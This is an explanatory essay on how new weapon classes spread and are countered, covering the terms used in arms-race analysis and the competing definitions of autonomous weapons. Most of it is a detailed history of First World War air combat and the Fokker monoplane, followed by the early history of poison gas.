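# How New Weapon Classes Spread and Are Countered, from Early Aircraft to Autonomous Weapons

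## What weapon classes, arms races and countermeasures are

Military historians, political scientists and arms-control lawyers study how a new weapon spreads from one army to others, how opponents learn to counter it, and how long each advantage lasts. Military aircraft are an unusually complete example. Armies first used aeroplanes in war for observation, beginning with an Italian reconnaissance flight over Libya in October 1911. Three years later a French crew shot down a German aircraft near Reims with a machine gun, and for the rest of the First World War the two sides fought for control of the air. Weapons that find and attack targets without a person's help are beginning to appear in combat. It is unclear whether they will follow the same course, from aiding soldiers on the ground to fighting each other, with every advantage copied or countered within months.

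A weapon class is a family of weapons that share a way of fighting, such as fighter aircraft, submarines or attack drones. Weapons in a class can differ greatly in maker, price and quality, but they are grouped together because learning to counter one usually helps an opponent counter the others.

In an invented example, Arland's army buys small camera drones to watch its border with Borland, then fits some of them with explosives. A soldier flies each one by radio, seeing through its camera. Soldiers call this a first-person-view drone. Within half a year Borland has bought similar drones, and so has a militia in a third country whose members watched videos of the attacks. This spread of a weapon or method from its first user to other states and armed groups is called diffusion. Lin-Greenberg's *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides for a 2024 course at the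 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the term from Everett Rogers, who studied new farming methods and used it for the way a new idea or tool passes, over time and through particular channels, among the members of a society. Weapons can also spread through channels such as espionage and captured wreckage.

Borland also starts jamming, which means transmitting radio noise or false signals to break a drone's control link or navigation. Jamming is a countermeasure, which is a device, tactic or organisation that reduces the effect of a particular weapon. A jamming transmitter is a device, moving supply lorries only in fog is a tactic, and a new unit that only watches for drones is an organisation. Arland responds with machine guidance, onboard software that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link is lost. Borland then builds interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in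 the air.

An arms race occurs when rivals build up or improve their weapons in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. If Borland had always meant to buy drones for its coastguard, and buys them at the planned pace, there is no race, however closely its purchases track Arland's. This is hard to judge in practice because nobody can observe the budget Borland would have passed without Arland. Much of the disagreement over whether competition in military AI is an arms race in the strict sense is about this comparison between what rivals do and what they would have done without each other.

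Arms races also differ in whether the rivals compete on numbers or quality. In a race in numbers, Arland has 1,000 drones, Borland builds up to 1,500, and Arland responds with 2,500, all of roughly the same type. Each purchase adds to the existing stock, and a foreign intelligence service can follow the race by counting. In a race in quality, the rivals compete to field a better type, which can make the old stock worthless. Once Borland's jamming works, Arland's 2,500 radio-controlled drones lose most of their value in a few weeks, and Arland has to replace them instead of adding to them. Buying early and in bulk is therefore sensible in a race in numbers but a gamble in a race in quality. Outsiders also find a race in quality harder to follow, particularly when the improvement is in software and the drone looks the same. Real races mix the two, and the mix determines how much a lead is worth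 and for how long.

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. Suppose Borland fires a missile costing 100,000 crowns at one of Arland's drones, which cost 500 each. The ratio is 200, and Borland will run out of missiles long before Arland runs out of drones. If Borland instead uses interceptor drones at 1,000 crowns each and needs two for every hit, the ratio falls to 4. Even a high ratio can be worth accepting while the missiles last, since a 100,000-crown missile may save a radar worth five million. The offence-defence balance is a broader comparison between the cost of attacking successfully and the cost of defending successfully. If Borland stops four drones in five, each successful attack costs Arland 2,500 crowns, which Arland's planners should compare with the value of what they hit.

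### What a state can do about a rival's weapon

A government that sees a rival gain a new weapon has four broad choices. Lin-Greenberg classes two as internal responses, adopting the innovation or countering it, and two as external, forming alliances or staying neutral. This classification assumes that states are rational and seek security in a world with no authority above them, so it leaves out prestige, habit and rivalry between armed services.

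Copying a new weapon is often the hardest response to it. In the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost per unit and on how much organisational capital it requires. Organisational capital is an armed force's intangible ability to change how it works. It tends to be greater in forces that define their task broadly, tolerate experiment and have not had long to become set in their ways. Chemical weapons needed little money or organisational capital and spread fast. Aircraft carriers needed a great deal of both, spread slowly, and gave their first users a long lead. Nuclear weapons were expensive but needed less reorganisation than carriers, and the theory predicts that they spread at a speed between the two. One reason to expect small drones to spread quickly is that commercial technology is cheaper than purely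 military technology, so more forces can afford to experiment with it. The theory covers a state's ability to adopt a weapon but does not explain why the state would want it.

Countering can be cheaper, since Borland doesn't need to build a drone industry to jam drones. But a counter works against the current version of the weapon, and Arland will be working on the next one.

Borland can ally with other states that also fear Arland, or with Arland itself and shelter behind the new weapon. Political scientists call the first balancing and the second bandwagoning. Either is attractive to a state that can afford neither the weapon nor the counter. Staying out suits a state that is far away or has no quarrel with Arland. According to Horowitz, late adopters also face lower barriers than pioneers did, so a patient government can let others pay for the failed experiments. But waiting leaves it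 exposed, because the first user gains power relative to everyone else for as long as its monopoly lasts.

These choices overlap in practice. Fighter aircraft were both a copy and a counter, because stopping an enemy's observation aircraft turned out to require another aircraft. Borland's interceptor drones are also both. When a countermeasure belongs to the same class as the weapon it opposes, that class spreads faster, because even a purely defensive state has to acquire weapons of that class.

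### The steps of an attack, and who performs them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Either a person or a machine can do each of the four steps of an attack: searching an area, identifying a possible target, deciding to attack it, and striking.

| Weapon | Search | Identify | Decide | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted first-person-view drone | Person | Person | Person | Person steers to impact |
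| Drone with machine guidance | Person | Person, sometimes with software's help | Person | Software steers the last stretch |
| Loitering munition, operator-controlled | Person or software | Person, often with software's help | Person | Person or software |
| Ship's automatic close-in gun | Radar | Software | Software, while the crew watch and can stop it | Machine |
| Loitering munition, radar-hunting | Sensor | Software | Software | Machine |
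| Landmine | None: the mine waits | Trigger | Trigger | Machine |

Researchers often describe the same scale in terms of a decision loop. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack without that person's choice, and on the loop when the weapon can attack by itself but a person supervises and can step in. The piloted drone and the drone with machine guidance both keep a person in the loop. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, the drones could also correct their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate by themselves on impact.

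A ship's close-in gun puts the crew on the loop. The fast-firing gun is linked to its own radar and shoots at missiles in their last seconds of flight. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, so the crew decide earlier, when they switch the gun to automatic.

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Operators closely control some of these weapons, while others may select and attack targets on their own. Just Security cites earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which operators largely piloted until the final dive. The Israeli Harpy could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Outsiders often cannot tell how autonomously a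 weapon was operating. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link, and some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

The landmine is the most independent weapon in the table if judged only by human involvement, because no person takes part in the attack after a soldier lays it. But it does not search for targets, and it is triggered by weight on a plate, which does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The Pentagon leaves mines out of its autonomous-weapons policy, and separate treaties deal with them.

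The weapons in the table differ both in who performs each step and in how much time passes between the last human act and the explosion. That gap is a fraction of a second for a piloted drone. It may be hours for the ship's gun, the maximum flight time for a radar-hunting munition, and years for a mine. The longer the gap, the more can change without anyone noticing.

### Where official definitions differ

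In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". It kept this definition when it revised the governing order, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The rest of the passage, quoted by the defence-technology news site DefenseScoop (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the ship's gun counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and most drones with machine guidance belong in this category.

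The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Before the Department of Defense revised its policy in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the policy neither required a "human in the loop" nor used the phrase. Officials who want to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. The department also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed meaning. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the policy within 90 days, so the wording may change.

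A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts works on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits that description even if a person sets the parameters of its targets beforehand or its users employ it only to damage objects.

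Delegations have argued over individual words in the definition of autonomous weapons. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recorded a continuing dispute in 2025 over "lethal". The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* listed the return of "identify" among the chair's changes for 2026. Each added verb narrows the category. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to qualify, it is excluded when a person does any one of the three. Campaigners prefer a broader definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", with no mention of lethality.

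The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group understood its description to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Just Security reads the American rule as classing a weapon as fully autonomous if it is both able and authorised to act alone. The American company Anduril says its Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. On Just Security's reading, the Altius is therefore run as a semi-autonomous weapon. On the chair's understanding, it would fall inside the UN category if it can complete an attack without that approval.

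In den Bosch also addressed groups of targets. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, that is a specific group. If they have named only a category and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the weapon still fits the description. Just Security describes a hard case between the two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one under the original order.

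The choice of definition affects the comparison with aircraft as well as the law. If the Harpy counts, autonomous weapons date to the early 1990s, and their slow spread over three decades needs explaining. If the class begins with the V2U, it is less than two years old, at about the stage aircraft had reached in 1913. Diplomats have not settled the definition. States agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting an instrument, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they did not commit to making it a binding treaty.

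### Why the question needs several kinds of evidence

Historians can trace the full development of some weapon classes. They can follow aircraft, for example, from the first flight over a battlefield to mass air combat, and check one side's claims against the other side's losses. But there are only a few such histories, and they differ in so many ways that a pattern across five or six weapon classes could easily be chance. There are many more engagements to study in the war in Ukraine, but the numbers are unreliable because armies and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate, and a drone lost to jamming can look much like one lost to a pilot's mistake. On a test range, staff can count every hit and change one condition at a time. But they also choose the targets and the weather, and the team playing the enemy rarely gets a month to adapt, even though adaptation is the main thing to be studied.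 Formal models make the logic of an arms race explicit but depend on their assumptions, and expert forecasts rely on judgement. A finding supported by several of these kinds of evidence is more reliable than one supported by a large amount of data of a single kind, because the errors in each kind have different causes.

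## The history of military aircraft from observation to air combat, 1909 to 1918

Armies first bought aeroplanes to see farther than cavalry patrols could. France was acquiring aircraft for reconnaissance by 1909, six years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and armies regularly used aircraft for scouting in their large manoeuvres from 1910. Popular accounts of senior generals insisting that aeroplanes would never replace the horse are a myth, according to the air-power historian Peter Gray in the University of Birmingham's *World War I shaped a century of air combat*.

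Italy took aeroplanes to Libya in 1911. On 1 November, within weeks of the first reconnaissance flight there, the pilot Giulio Gavotti carried out the first bombing raid from an aeroplane, throwing four grenades by hand. An international declaration of 1899 had tried to forbid bombing from balloons. Italy's Ottoman opponents had no aeroplanes in Libya, so nobody yet had to work out how one aircraft could stop another.

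### Why observers became targets

When war came in August 1914, British crews flew daily to follow the German army through Belgium and France. Their aircraft were slow and unreliable but steady. In the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Craig Morris of the United States Air Force Academy lists the British B.E.2a and the German Taube among the types that were easy to fly and could take a pilot, and sometimes an observer, well behind enemy lines and back. Crews also directed artillery at targets the gunners could not see. The observer watched where each shell landed and signalled corrections until the battery hit the target. Crews later took photographs too, and *The War in the Air* (Jones, 1928), the British official history, places the first maps made from air photographs at the battle of Neuve Chapelle in March 1915.

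A map captured in 1915 suggests how valuable a single observer could be. On 25 July, Captain Lanoe Hawker shot down a German Albatros that was spotting for artillery over the Ypres salient. British soldiers found a map on the observer's body. It marked the exact position of a British battery that had been firing at the time, as well as four German batteries, one of which British airmen had been trying to find for weeks.

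An army can counter an aerial observer by hiding its guns or getting rid of the observer. Both sides hid their guns, and some batteries set off fake flashes in dummy pits. But a column of troops on an open road cannot hide in daylight, and shooting the observer down also deprives the enemy of an aircraft and a trained crew. Good observation therefore gave each side a reason to fight in the air before either had an aircraft suited to fighting.

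Most crews had little to fight with. W. S. Douglas, a British observer, recalled meeting a German two-seater about 100 yards away when neither he nor his pilot had a weapon. The two crews waved to each other and went on working, and Douglas carried a carbine after that. On 26 August 1914 the Russian pilot Pyotr Nesterov rammed an Austro-Hungarian aircraft, destroying both aircraft and killing everyone aboard. Joseph Frantz and Louis Quenault, the French crew who won the fight near Reims on 5 October, had already fought eleven times without bringing anyone down, because they had only revolvers.

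On 5 October, Frantz and Quenault had a machine gun, which the aircraft's builder, Gabriel Voisin, had mounted on a tripod for them without their superiors' approval. The German observer had only a carbine. The machine gun tended to jam, so Quenault fired single shots, and Frantz knew from experience that he had to get within about ten metres. They brought the German aircraft down after a quarter of an hour and 47 rounds, by which time the gun had jammed.

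Before the war, British planners expected aircraft to carry machine guns. They thought the gun should fire forwards from a pusher, an aircraft with its engine and propeller behind the crew. A few armed Maurice Farman pushers reached France in September 1914 but were too slow to force a fight. The Vickers Fighter, a better pusher that British pilots had tried in July 1914, did not arrive until 5 February 1915. Its engine was so unreliable at first that one pilot made 22 forced landings in 30 flights.

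Crews improvised while they waited for guns. One pilot tried to tangle a German propeller with a weight on 150 feet of cable, and someone proposed trailing a bomb fitted with hooks. Rifles worked better. On 15 April 1915, Second Lieutenant J. F. Lascelles fired 24 rifle shots at a German two-seater from about 80 yards and killed the pilot.

Once some opponents carried machine guns, an aircraft without one could no longer safely work alone. By July 1915 British commanders usually sent only aircraft with machine guns on distant reconnaissance. In August they began adding fighter escorts, and by the end of September two squadrons needed a Vickers Fighter to escort every long reconnaissance they flew for the army command. German fighters were not yet numerous. Lieutenant-Colonel Robert Brooke-Popham, a staff officer of the Royal Flying Corps (the British army's air service), predicted in August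 that a German offensive would start the real struggle for air supremacy, in which numbers would be essential. He pointed out that the British army in France had grown from four divisions to thirty, but its flying squadrons only from four to eleven.

### Firing through the propeller

A gun fixed to point straight ahead lets the pilot aim by steering the aircraft, but on the faster "tractor" types the propeller is at the front, in the line of fire. British mechanics fixed some guns at an angle, so the pilot had to fly in one direction and shoot in another. They mounted others on the upper wing to fire over the propeller, but pilots struggled to change the ammunition drum there.

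Stopping a machine gun whenever a propeller blade was in the way would not have worked, because the blades passed too often for the gun to complete a shot between them. A two-bladed propeller turning 1,200 times a minute, for example, sends a blade past the muzzle 40 times a second, while a machine gun of the period fired about seven rounds a second.

The devices that worked triggered the gun when the propeller blades were clear instead of interrupting its fire when they were in the way, although people called them interrupter gears as well as synchronization gears. A cam driven by the engine pushed a rod that pulled the trigger, in the simplest arrangement once per turn of the propeller. Most pulls had no effect because the gun was still reloading, and it fired on the first pull after it was ready. If reloading takes 0.15 seconds, a propeller running at 1,200 turns a minute turns exactly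 three times while the gun reloads, and the gun fires 400 rounds a minute. At 1,300 turns a minute, the third pull comes slightly too soon, so the gun fires on the fourth and the rate drops to 325.

The gun also had to fire the instant the rod moved. The Lewis gun, the standard British aircraft weapon, was poorly suited to this because its bolt started from an open position and the delay between trigger and shot varied. Guns based on the older Maxim design, including the German Parabellum and the British Vickers, were better suited because they kept a cartridge ready in a closed breech. The ammunition had to ignite promptly too, since a delay of a fraction of a second, which made no difference to an infantryman, could put a bullet through a propeller blade.

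Inventors had described most of this before the war. August Euler patented a fixed forward-firing gun in Germany in 1910. Franz Schneider, a Swiss engineer working in Germany, patented a gear linking propeller and gun in 1913, and the magazine *Flugsport* published it the next year. The French aircraft maker Raymond Saulnier built such a gear. According to Jones, similar suggestions in Britain came to nothing.

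Armies had reasons to pass over early proposals for synchronizing a machine gun with the propeller. On 1 January 1914 Major Siegert of the German General Staff recommended a light, air-cooled machine gun for aircraft, but he called linking it to the propeller "an affectation", because the pilot would have to fly straight at the enemy to shoot. With two men aboard, a gun that the observer could swing in any direction looked more useful. Saulnier's tests failed because the Hotchkiss gun the French army had lent him could not fire reliably one shot at a time, and they ended when he had to return it. Armies also saw no urgency, since none had yet lost an aircraft to another aircraft.

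Saulnier then turned to armouring the propeller with steel wedges. Most bullets fired through a spinning propeller miss the blades, and the wedges deflected the few that hit. They made the propeller less efficient, and the impacts probably strained the engine, but the device worked. The French pilot Roland Garros had a set fitted to his Morane-Saulnier and shot down three German aircraft, the first on 1 April 1915.

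On 18 April Garros had to land behind German lines. He set fire to his aircraft but failed to hide what the wedges were for, and the German authorities asked several manufacturers to copy them. One of these, the company of Anthony Fokker, a Dutch designer working in Germany, instead produced a working synchronization gear. Fokker later claimed to have produced it in 48 hours, though his engineer Heinrich Lübbe probably designed it. On 1 July Kurt Wintgens, flying a Fokker monoplane with the new gear, attacked a French Morane near Lunéville. The Germans did not confirm his claim, but French records show that a Morane came down there that day with a wounded crew.

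That was 74 days after Garros's capture. The Germans learned from his aircraft that a fixed gun firing forwards worked in combat, which Siegert had doubted. They cannot have learned from it how to synchronize a gun, because it had no synchronization gear, but they already had engineers and a suitable gun.

### The Fokker monoplane in numbers

British newspapers coined the name "Fokker Scourge" for the period that followed. They did so in mid-1916, during a campaign against the government factory that designed many British aircraft. By then, newer Allied fighters had already outclassed the Fokker. Jones calls the period the Fokker supremacy and dates it from about October 1915 to May 1916. In other accounts, it was fading by March.

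The Fokker had a real advantage. Its pilots waited high over their own lines, dived on a target from behind, preferably out of the sun, fired one long burst and kept diving until they were out of range before climbing to attack again. Their guns were belt-fed, while a British gunner had to change the drum on his Lewis gun after 47 rounds.

However, only about 15 Fokkers were in service at the end of July 1915, and about 40 by December. The German command handed them out in ones and twos to reconnaissance units, whose pilots flew them when they had no other duties. The official list credits Fokker pilots with no more than 28 victories in the second half of 1915, and Max Immelmann and Oswald Boelcke won 13 of them.

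British losses rose from 6 aircraft in June 1915 to 30 in January 1916. But the British force at the front was also growing, from 85 aircraft in March 1915 to 161 in September, and more aircraft flying over enemy lines would have meant more losses even if the enemy had not changed. Jones records when each new squadron arrived, so monthly losses can also be compared with the size of the force after September.

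| Month | British aircraft lost | British squadrons in France, early in the month | Lost per squadron |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1915 | 10 | about 11 | 0.9 |
| September 1915 | 14 | 11 or 12 | 1.2–1.3 |
| October 1915 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| November 1915 | 16 | 13 | 1.2 |
| December 1915 | 17 | 14 | 1.2 |
| January 1916 | 30 | 16 | 1.9 |

The loss rate hardly changed between September and December, although the number of Fokkers grew most in those months. The British lost 15 aircraft in July, nearly as many as in November, even though their pilots did not report a Fokker until the end of July.

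The 28 victories equal only a third of the 84 aircraft the British lost between July and December, and many were over French aircraft. In January, the worst month, Fokker pilots claimed 13 victories, again mostly against the French, so they can account for at most about six of the 30 British losses. The claims probably undercount Fokker victories, as the Wintgens case suggests, but the true number would have to be far higher for the Fokker to be the main cause of British losses.

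The individual losses Jones describes support the same conclusion. His account of November and December names 16 aircraft that failed to return. He attributes four to Fokker pilots, one to a German two-seater, and one to engine trouble in a 40-mile-an-hour headwind. For the other ten, he gives either no cause or no type of attacker. The monthly totals for November and December add up to 33, so his account covers only some of the losses and supports those totals only loosely. It does show that British crews faced many dangers besides the Fokkers. The prevailing wind in France blew from the west, so they flew quickly into German territory but slowly home, often with a damaged engine or a wounded pilot.

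Jones concludes that the Fokker's effect on morale was "far greater than its actual success justified". He was writing an official history of the British service, so he had some interest in this conclusion, but the numbers support it. In October 1915 headquarters was already worried that pilots were avoiding combat.

The forty or so Fokkers took far more British aircraft away from observation than they shot down. On 14 January 1916 Royal Flying Corps headquarters ordered that every reconnaissance aircraft must have at least three fighting escorts in close formation, and that the crew must turn back if any of them became detached. A job that had needed one aircraft now needed at least four, while the army's demands stayed the same. Jones calls this "equivalent to a shrinkage of the Flying Corps strength". On 7 February commanders assigned twelve escorts to a single aircraft that was to observe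 Belgian railway lines, but the flight did not take place.

### How the Allies countered the Fokker

Close formation came first because it needed no new equipment. In one British pattern, the reconnaissance aircraft led and two escorts flew behind it, one on each side and 500 feet higher. A third escort flew 500 feet above them. On 7 February, fourteen German aircraft followed a formation of this kind over Belgium. Two Fokker pilots made brief, inaccurate attacks, the rest did not attack, and the formation crossed back over the lines intact. It then met two more German aircraft returning from bombing, and one of the escort pilots was fatally wounded.

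The first new fighters to follow, the British F.E.2b and D.H.2, had no synchronization gear. They needed none because they were pushers, with the propeller behind the crew and out of the way of forward fire. The F.E.2b carried an observer who could stand up and fire backwards over the top wing, and the first full squadron of them reached France on 23 January 1916. The single-seat D.H.2 arrived about two weeks later. It was slow, at 86 miles an hour, but could out-turn the Fokker. Commanders kept its pilots on training patrols until late April. On 25 April two D.H.2 pilots escorting a reconnaissance aircraft beat off repeated attacks. Five days later a Fokker pilot dived so steeply to escape a D.H.2 that he crashed onto a roof in Bapaume before anyone had fired at him.

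General Sir Henry Rawlinson, whose Fourth Army was preparing to attack on the Somme, reported that between 15 and 18 May his airmen photographed the German trenches along more than 20 miles of front without a single Fokker attack.

France responded with the Nieuport, a small tractor biplane with a gun above the wing. It could climb to 10,000 feet in ten and a half minutes, compared with 25 for the D.H.2. The French concentrated Nieuports at Verdun, where the Germans had attacked on 21 February 1916 with a clear advantage in the air. According to a Canadian official history, the French had only one fighter squadron and three reconnaissance squadrons there at the start.

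At Verdun, both sides began to group their fighters, which they had previously scattered among other units. The Germans at first patrolled fixed zones from dawn to dusk to keep French aircraft out, but French pilots found that they could still go more or less where they liked. General von Hoeppner, who later commanded the German air service, agreed that these patrols had wasted effort. The Germans then gathered their Fokkers into two groups, one of which was associated with Boelcke, and French losses rose. The French responded by guarding their observers closely. Jones says they lost their superiority as a result, until they went back to attacking German aircraft far from the battlefield.

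Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the British flying squadrons in France, concluded that fighters should attack and should have their own squadrons. In late April he told his commanders that he would remove the fighters from the squadrons that worked directly with the infantry and artillery, and he had finished by mid-August. The argument for separate fighter squadrons seems strong, since both sides reached it independently. The argument for constant attack is weaker, because Nieuports arrived at Verdun in growing numbers during March and April, while French tactics were changing, and nobody can say how much of the French recovery came from the tactics.

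On 8 April 1916 a German pilot made a forced landing behind British lines, and the British captured his Fokker intact. They found that it performed worse than its reputation suggested.

British engineers had not copied the German device, since a Bristol Scout fitted with a Vickers synchronization gear had reached France on 25 March, two weeks before the capture. The German command had forbidden its Fokker pilots to cross the lines, to keep the gear out of enemy hands. That rule probably helped protect the secret for nine months, but it also kept the best German fighters away from Allied observers working over their own side of the lines.

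British synchronisation gears hardly mattered in the summer of 1916. Squadrons had few aircraft fitted with them, and Jones gives them only a minor part in British superiority over the Somme. The Allies had overcome the German advantage mostly with aircraft that did not need such gears, and with better organisation.

### Guns on the ground

Anti-aircraft guns were another way to stop an observer, and the British were slow to develop them. When war began, their army had no moderately efficient anti-aircraft weapon, only a few one-pounder guns whose shells did not burst in the air, so a pilot could fly on without knowing that anyone had fired at him. By January 1915 a converted 13-pounder field gun on a motor chassis had proved itself. That summer, however, the army banned its high-explosive shell, which sometimes blew up the gun, and did not lift the ban until April 1916. The British wanted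 every division to have a two-gun section, but at the end of July 1915 they had only 13 sections for 28 divisions in France.

German anti-aircraft guns were better, and in mid-1915 British aircraft suffered far more from ground fire than from enemy aircraft. Aircraft rarely came back from over the lines without splinter damage, and repairs could ground them for days. The scale of the damage from ground fire is one more reason to doubt that the Fokker caused most of that year's losses.

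The number of British anti-aircraft guns then grew quickly. Sir Douglas Haig, the commander-in-chief, had 67 in February 1916, 113 when the Somme offensive began on 1 July, and 169 when it ended in November. Most of the guns' effect was indirect. They kept German crews at high altitude and harassed them as they worked, their shell bursts showed friendly pilots where the enemy was, and areas with their own guns needed fewer fighters to guard them.

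### The swings of 1916 to 1918

The British had 27 squadrons in France on 1 July 1916, up from 12 the previous October, and they controlled the air for most of the Somme battle. Jones quotes the German state archive as crediting the first British infantry successes there to better cooperation between aircraft and artillery. The Germans responded by copying the Allies' organisation and introducing better aircraft. They set up dedicated fighter squadrons called *Jagdstaffeln* and staffed them with proven pilots, who received extra training in fighter schools. Albatros and Halberstadt fighters replaced the Fokker, and the Albatros carried two synchronized guns.

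Boelcke's squadron received its first new aircraft on 16 September 1916. The next morning he led five pilots against eight British bombers and their six escorts, and about seven other German fighters joined in. The British lost four of the escorts and two of the bombers. Six days later three of six Martinsyde fighters on patrol near Cambrai failed to return. On 24 September the British sent out 60 pilots in one sweep to catch the new German fighters, but achieved little.

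The British observers kept working despite the German fighters. Trenchard reported on 17 September that only 14 German aircraft had crossed the Fourth Army's lines in a week, against about 2,000 to 3,000 British crossings in the other direction, and that German fighters had hardly troubled the aircraft working for the artillery and infantry. German pilots won most of the individual fights but did not gain air superiority, because they fought mainly over their own side of the lines. British losses were still high, and after the battle Haig asked for twenty more fighter squadrons.

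The German advantage was greatest in the spring of 1917. Wells (2016), in *Aircraft, Fighter and Pursuit*, writes that successive Albatros models were superior to many Allied types for several months that year and caused thousands of British and French casualties. British airmen remembered the worst month as Bloody April. The S.E.5, which Wells calls the British response to the Albatros D.III, entered service that April, and British factories eventually built more than 5,200 of them. The Sopwith Camel, with two synchronized guns, followed in mid-1917, and the French replaced their Nieuports with the faster SPAD. In 1918 Germany had the Fokker D.VII, which some historians consider the best fighter of the war. The armistice of 11 November 1918 specifically named it among the aircraft that Germany had to surrender.

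Each side copied the other's aircraft. In 1916 the German authorities were so worried about the Nieuport that they ordered domestic firms to copy it, and some Fokker pilots flew captured ones. Fokker's triplane, famous as Manfred von Richthofen's aircraft, followed an earlier British one made by Sopwith. Tactics spread as well. Pilots who had hunted alone in 1915 later flew in pairs and then in formations, and Boelcke wrote down rules of air combat that air forces still teach.

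Neither side kept a lead in the air for long, but casualties kept rising. The Canadian history, in tables on the Government of Canada site, counts 26 casualties among Canadians in the British flying services in 1915, 182 in 1916, 839 in 1917 and 1,807 in 1918. The increase shows the growing human toll of the air war, but not that flying became more dangerous for each airman, because the number of Canadians flying was also growing.

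### How long each advantage lasted

The table below uses these dates to estimate roughly how much time passed between the first effective use of each innovation and the other side's first working counter.

| Advantage | First in use | Counter or copy | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scouting over France | August 1914 | One aircraft shoots down another | 5 October 1914 | about 2 months |
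| French fixed gun with deflector wedges | 1 April 1915 | German synchronized gun in combat | 1 July 1915 | 3 months |
| German synchronized gun | 1 July 1915 | British order for escorts in formation | 14 January 1916 | 6½ months |
| German synchronized gun | 1 July 1915 | British synchronized gun reaches France | 25 March 1916 | 9 months |
| German synchronized gun | 1 July 1915 | D.H.2 pilots beat off Fokkers | 25 April 1916 | 10 months |
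| Allied fighters that could beat the Fokker | 25 April 1916 | First new German fighter squadron in action | 17 September 1916 | 5 months |
| Albatros fighters in dedicated squadrons | 17 September 1916 | S.E.5 enters service | April 1917 | about 7 months |

The intervals ranged from two to ten months, so "within months" is right. They did not get shorter as the war went on, even though factories and air staffs had become much larger and more experienced.

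The figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. The British met Fokkers in significant numbers only from October 1915, and counting from then, the escort order took about three months and the D.H.2 about six and a half. A counter also appears well before it has much effect. The S.E.5 arrived in April 1917, but according to Wells the Albatros stayed ahead of many Allied types for months that year. The choice of rows also involves some hindsight, because historians remember the counters that worked, and the table omits unsuccessful ones like the bomb on hooks.

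Captured equipment seems to speed up copying. Germany had a working gun 74 days after Garros came down, while Britain, with no Fokker to examine, needed about nine months to field its own gear. This is only one comparison, however, and the Germans also already had a closed-bolt gun, whereas the British began by trying to adapt the Lewis.

Flying in formation required no new invention or manufacturing. The British could have ordered it in August 1915, but they had few spare aircraft to use as escorts and did not order it until January 1916, when they were already suffering heavy losses on long reconnaissance flights. The new D.H.2 fighters reached France less than four weeks after the formation order.

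## Other weapon classes compared: gas, submarines, tanks, homing torpedoes and flying bombs

The two-to-ten-month cycle of the air war could be peculiar to aircraft, which in 1915 were cheap, flimsy and easy to redesign. This section checks that possibility against the histories of other weapons. Poison gas, submarines and tanks all came into heavy use in the First World War, as fighters did. A German torpedo of 1943 and a German flying bomb of 1944 are closer to today's autonomous weapons because both steered themselves after launch.

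### Poison gas, 1915 to 1918

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. The defenders fled or suffocated, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later, on 25 September. It copied the weapon quickly because chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical and the method needed only cylinders and a favourable wind. The wind at Loos was poor, and in places the gas drifted back over British troops.

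Soldiers began protecting themselves long before their own side could retaliate. Within days they were breathing through damp cloth pads, and by the summer British troops had flannel hoods soaked in neutralising chemicals. In December 1915 Germany added phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine and harder to notice. The British small box respirator, which drew air through a canister of filtering chemicals, protected well against both gases, but the army began issuing it only in 1916 and did not finish equipping everyone until early 1917.

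Once masks worked, Germany turned to mustard gas, which also injures people who do not breathe it in. German guns first fired it near Ypres on the night of 12 July 1917. It burned skin and eyes and lingered on the ground for days, and no army had a full defence against it by the armistice. It was also much harder to make than chlorine. France first used its own in June 1918, 11 months after the German attack, and British-made mustard gas reached the front only in September.

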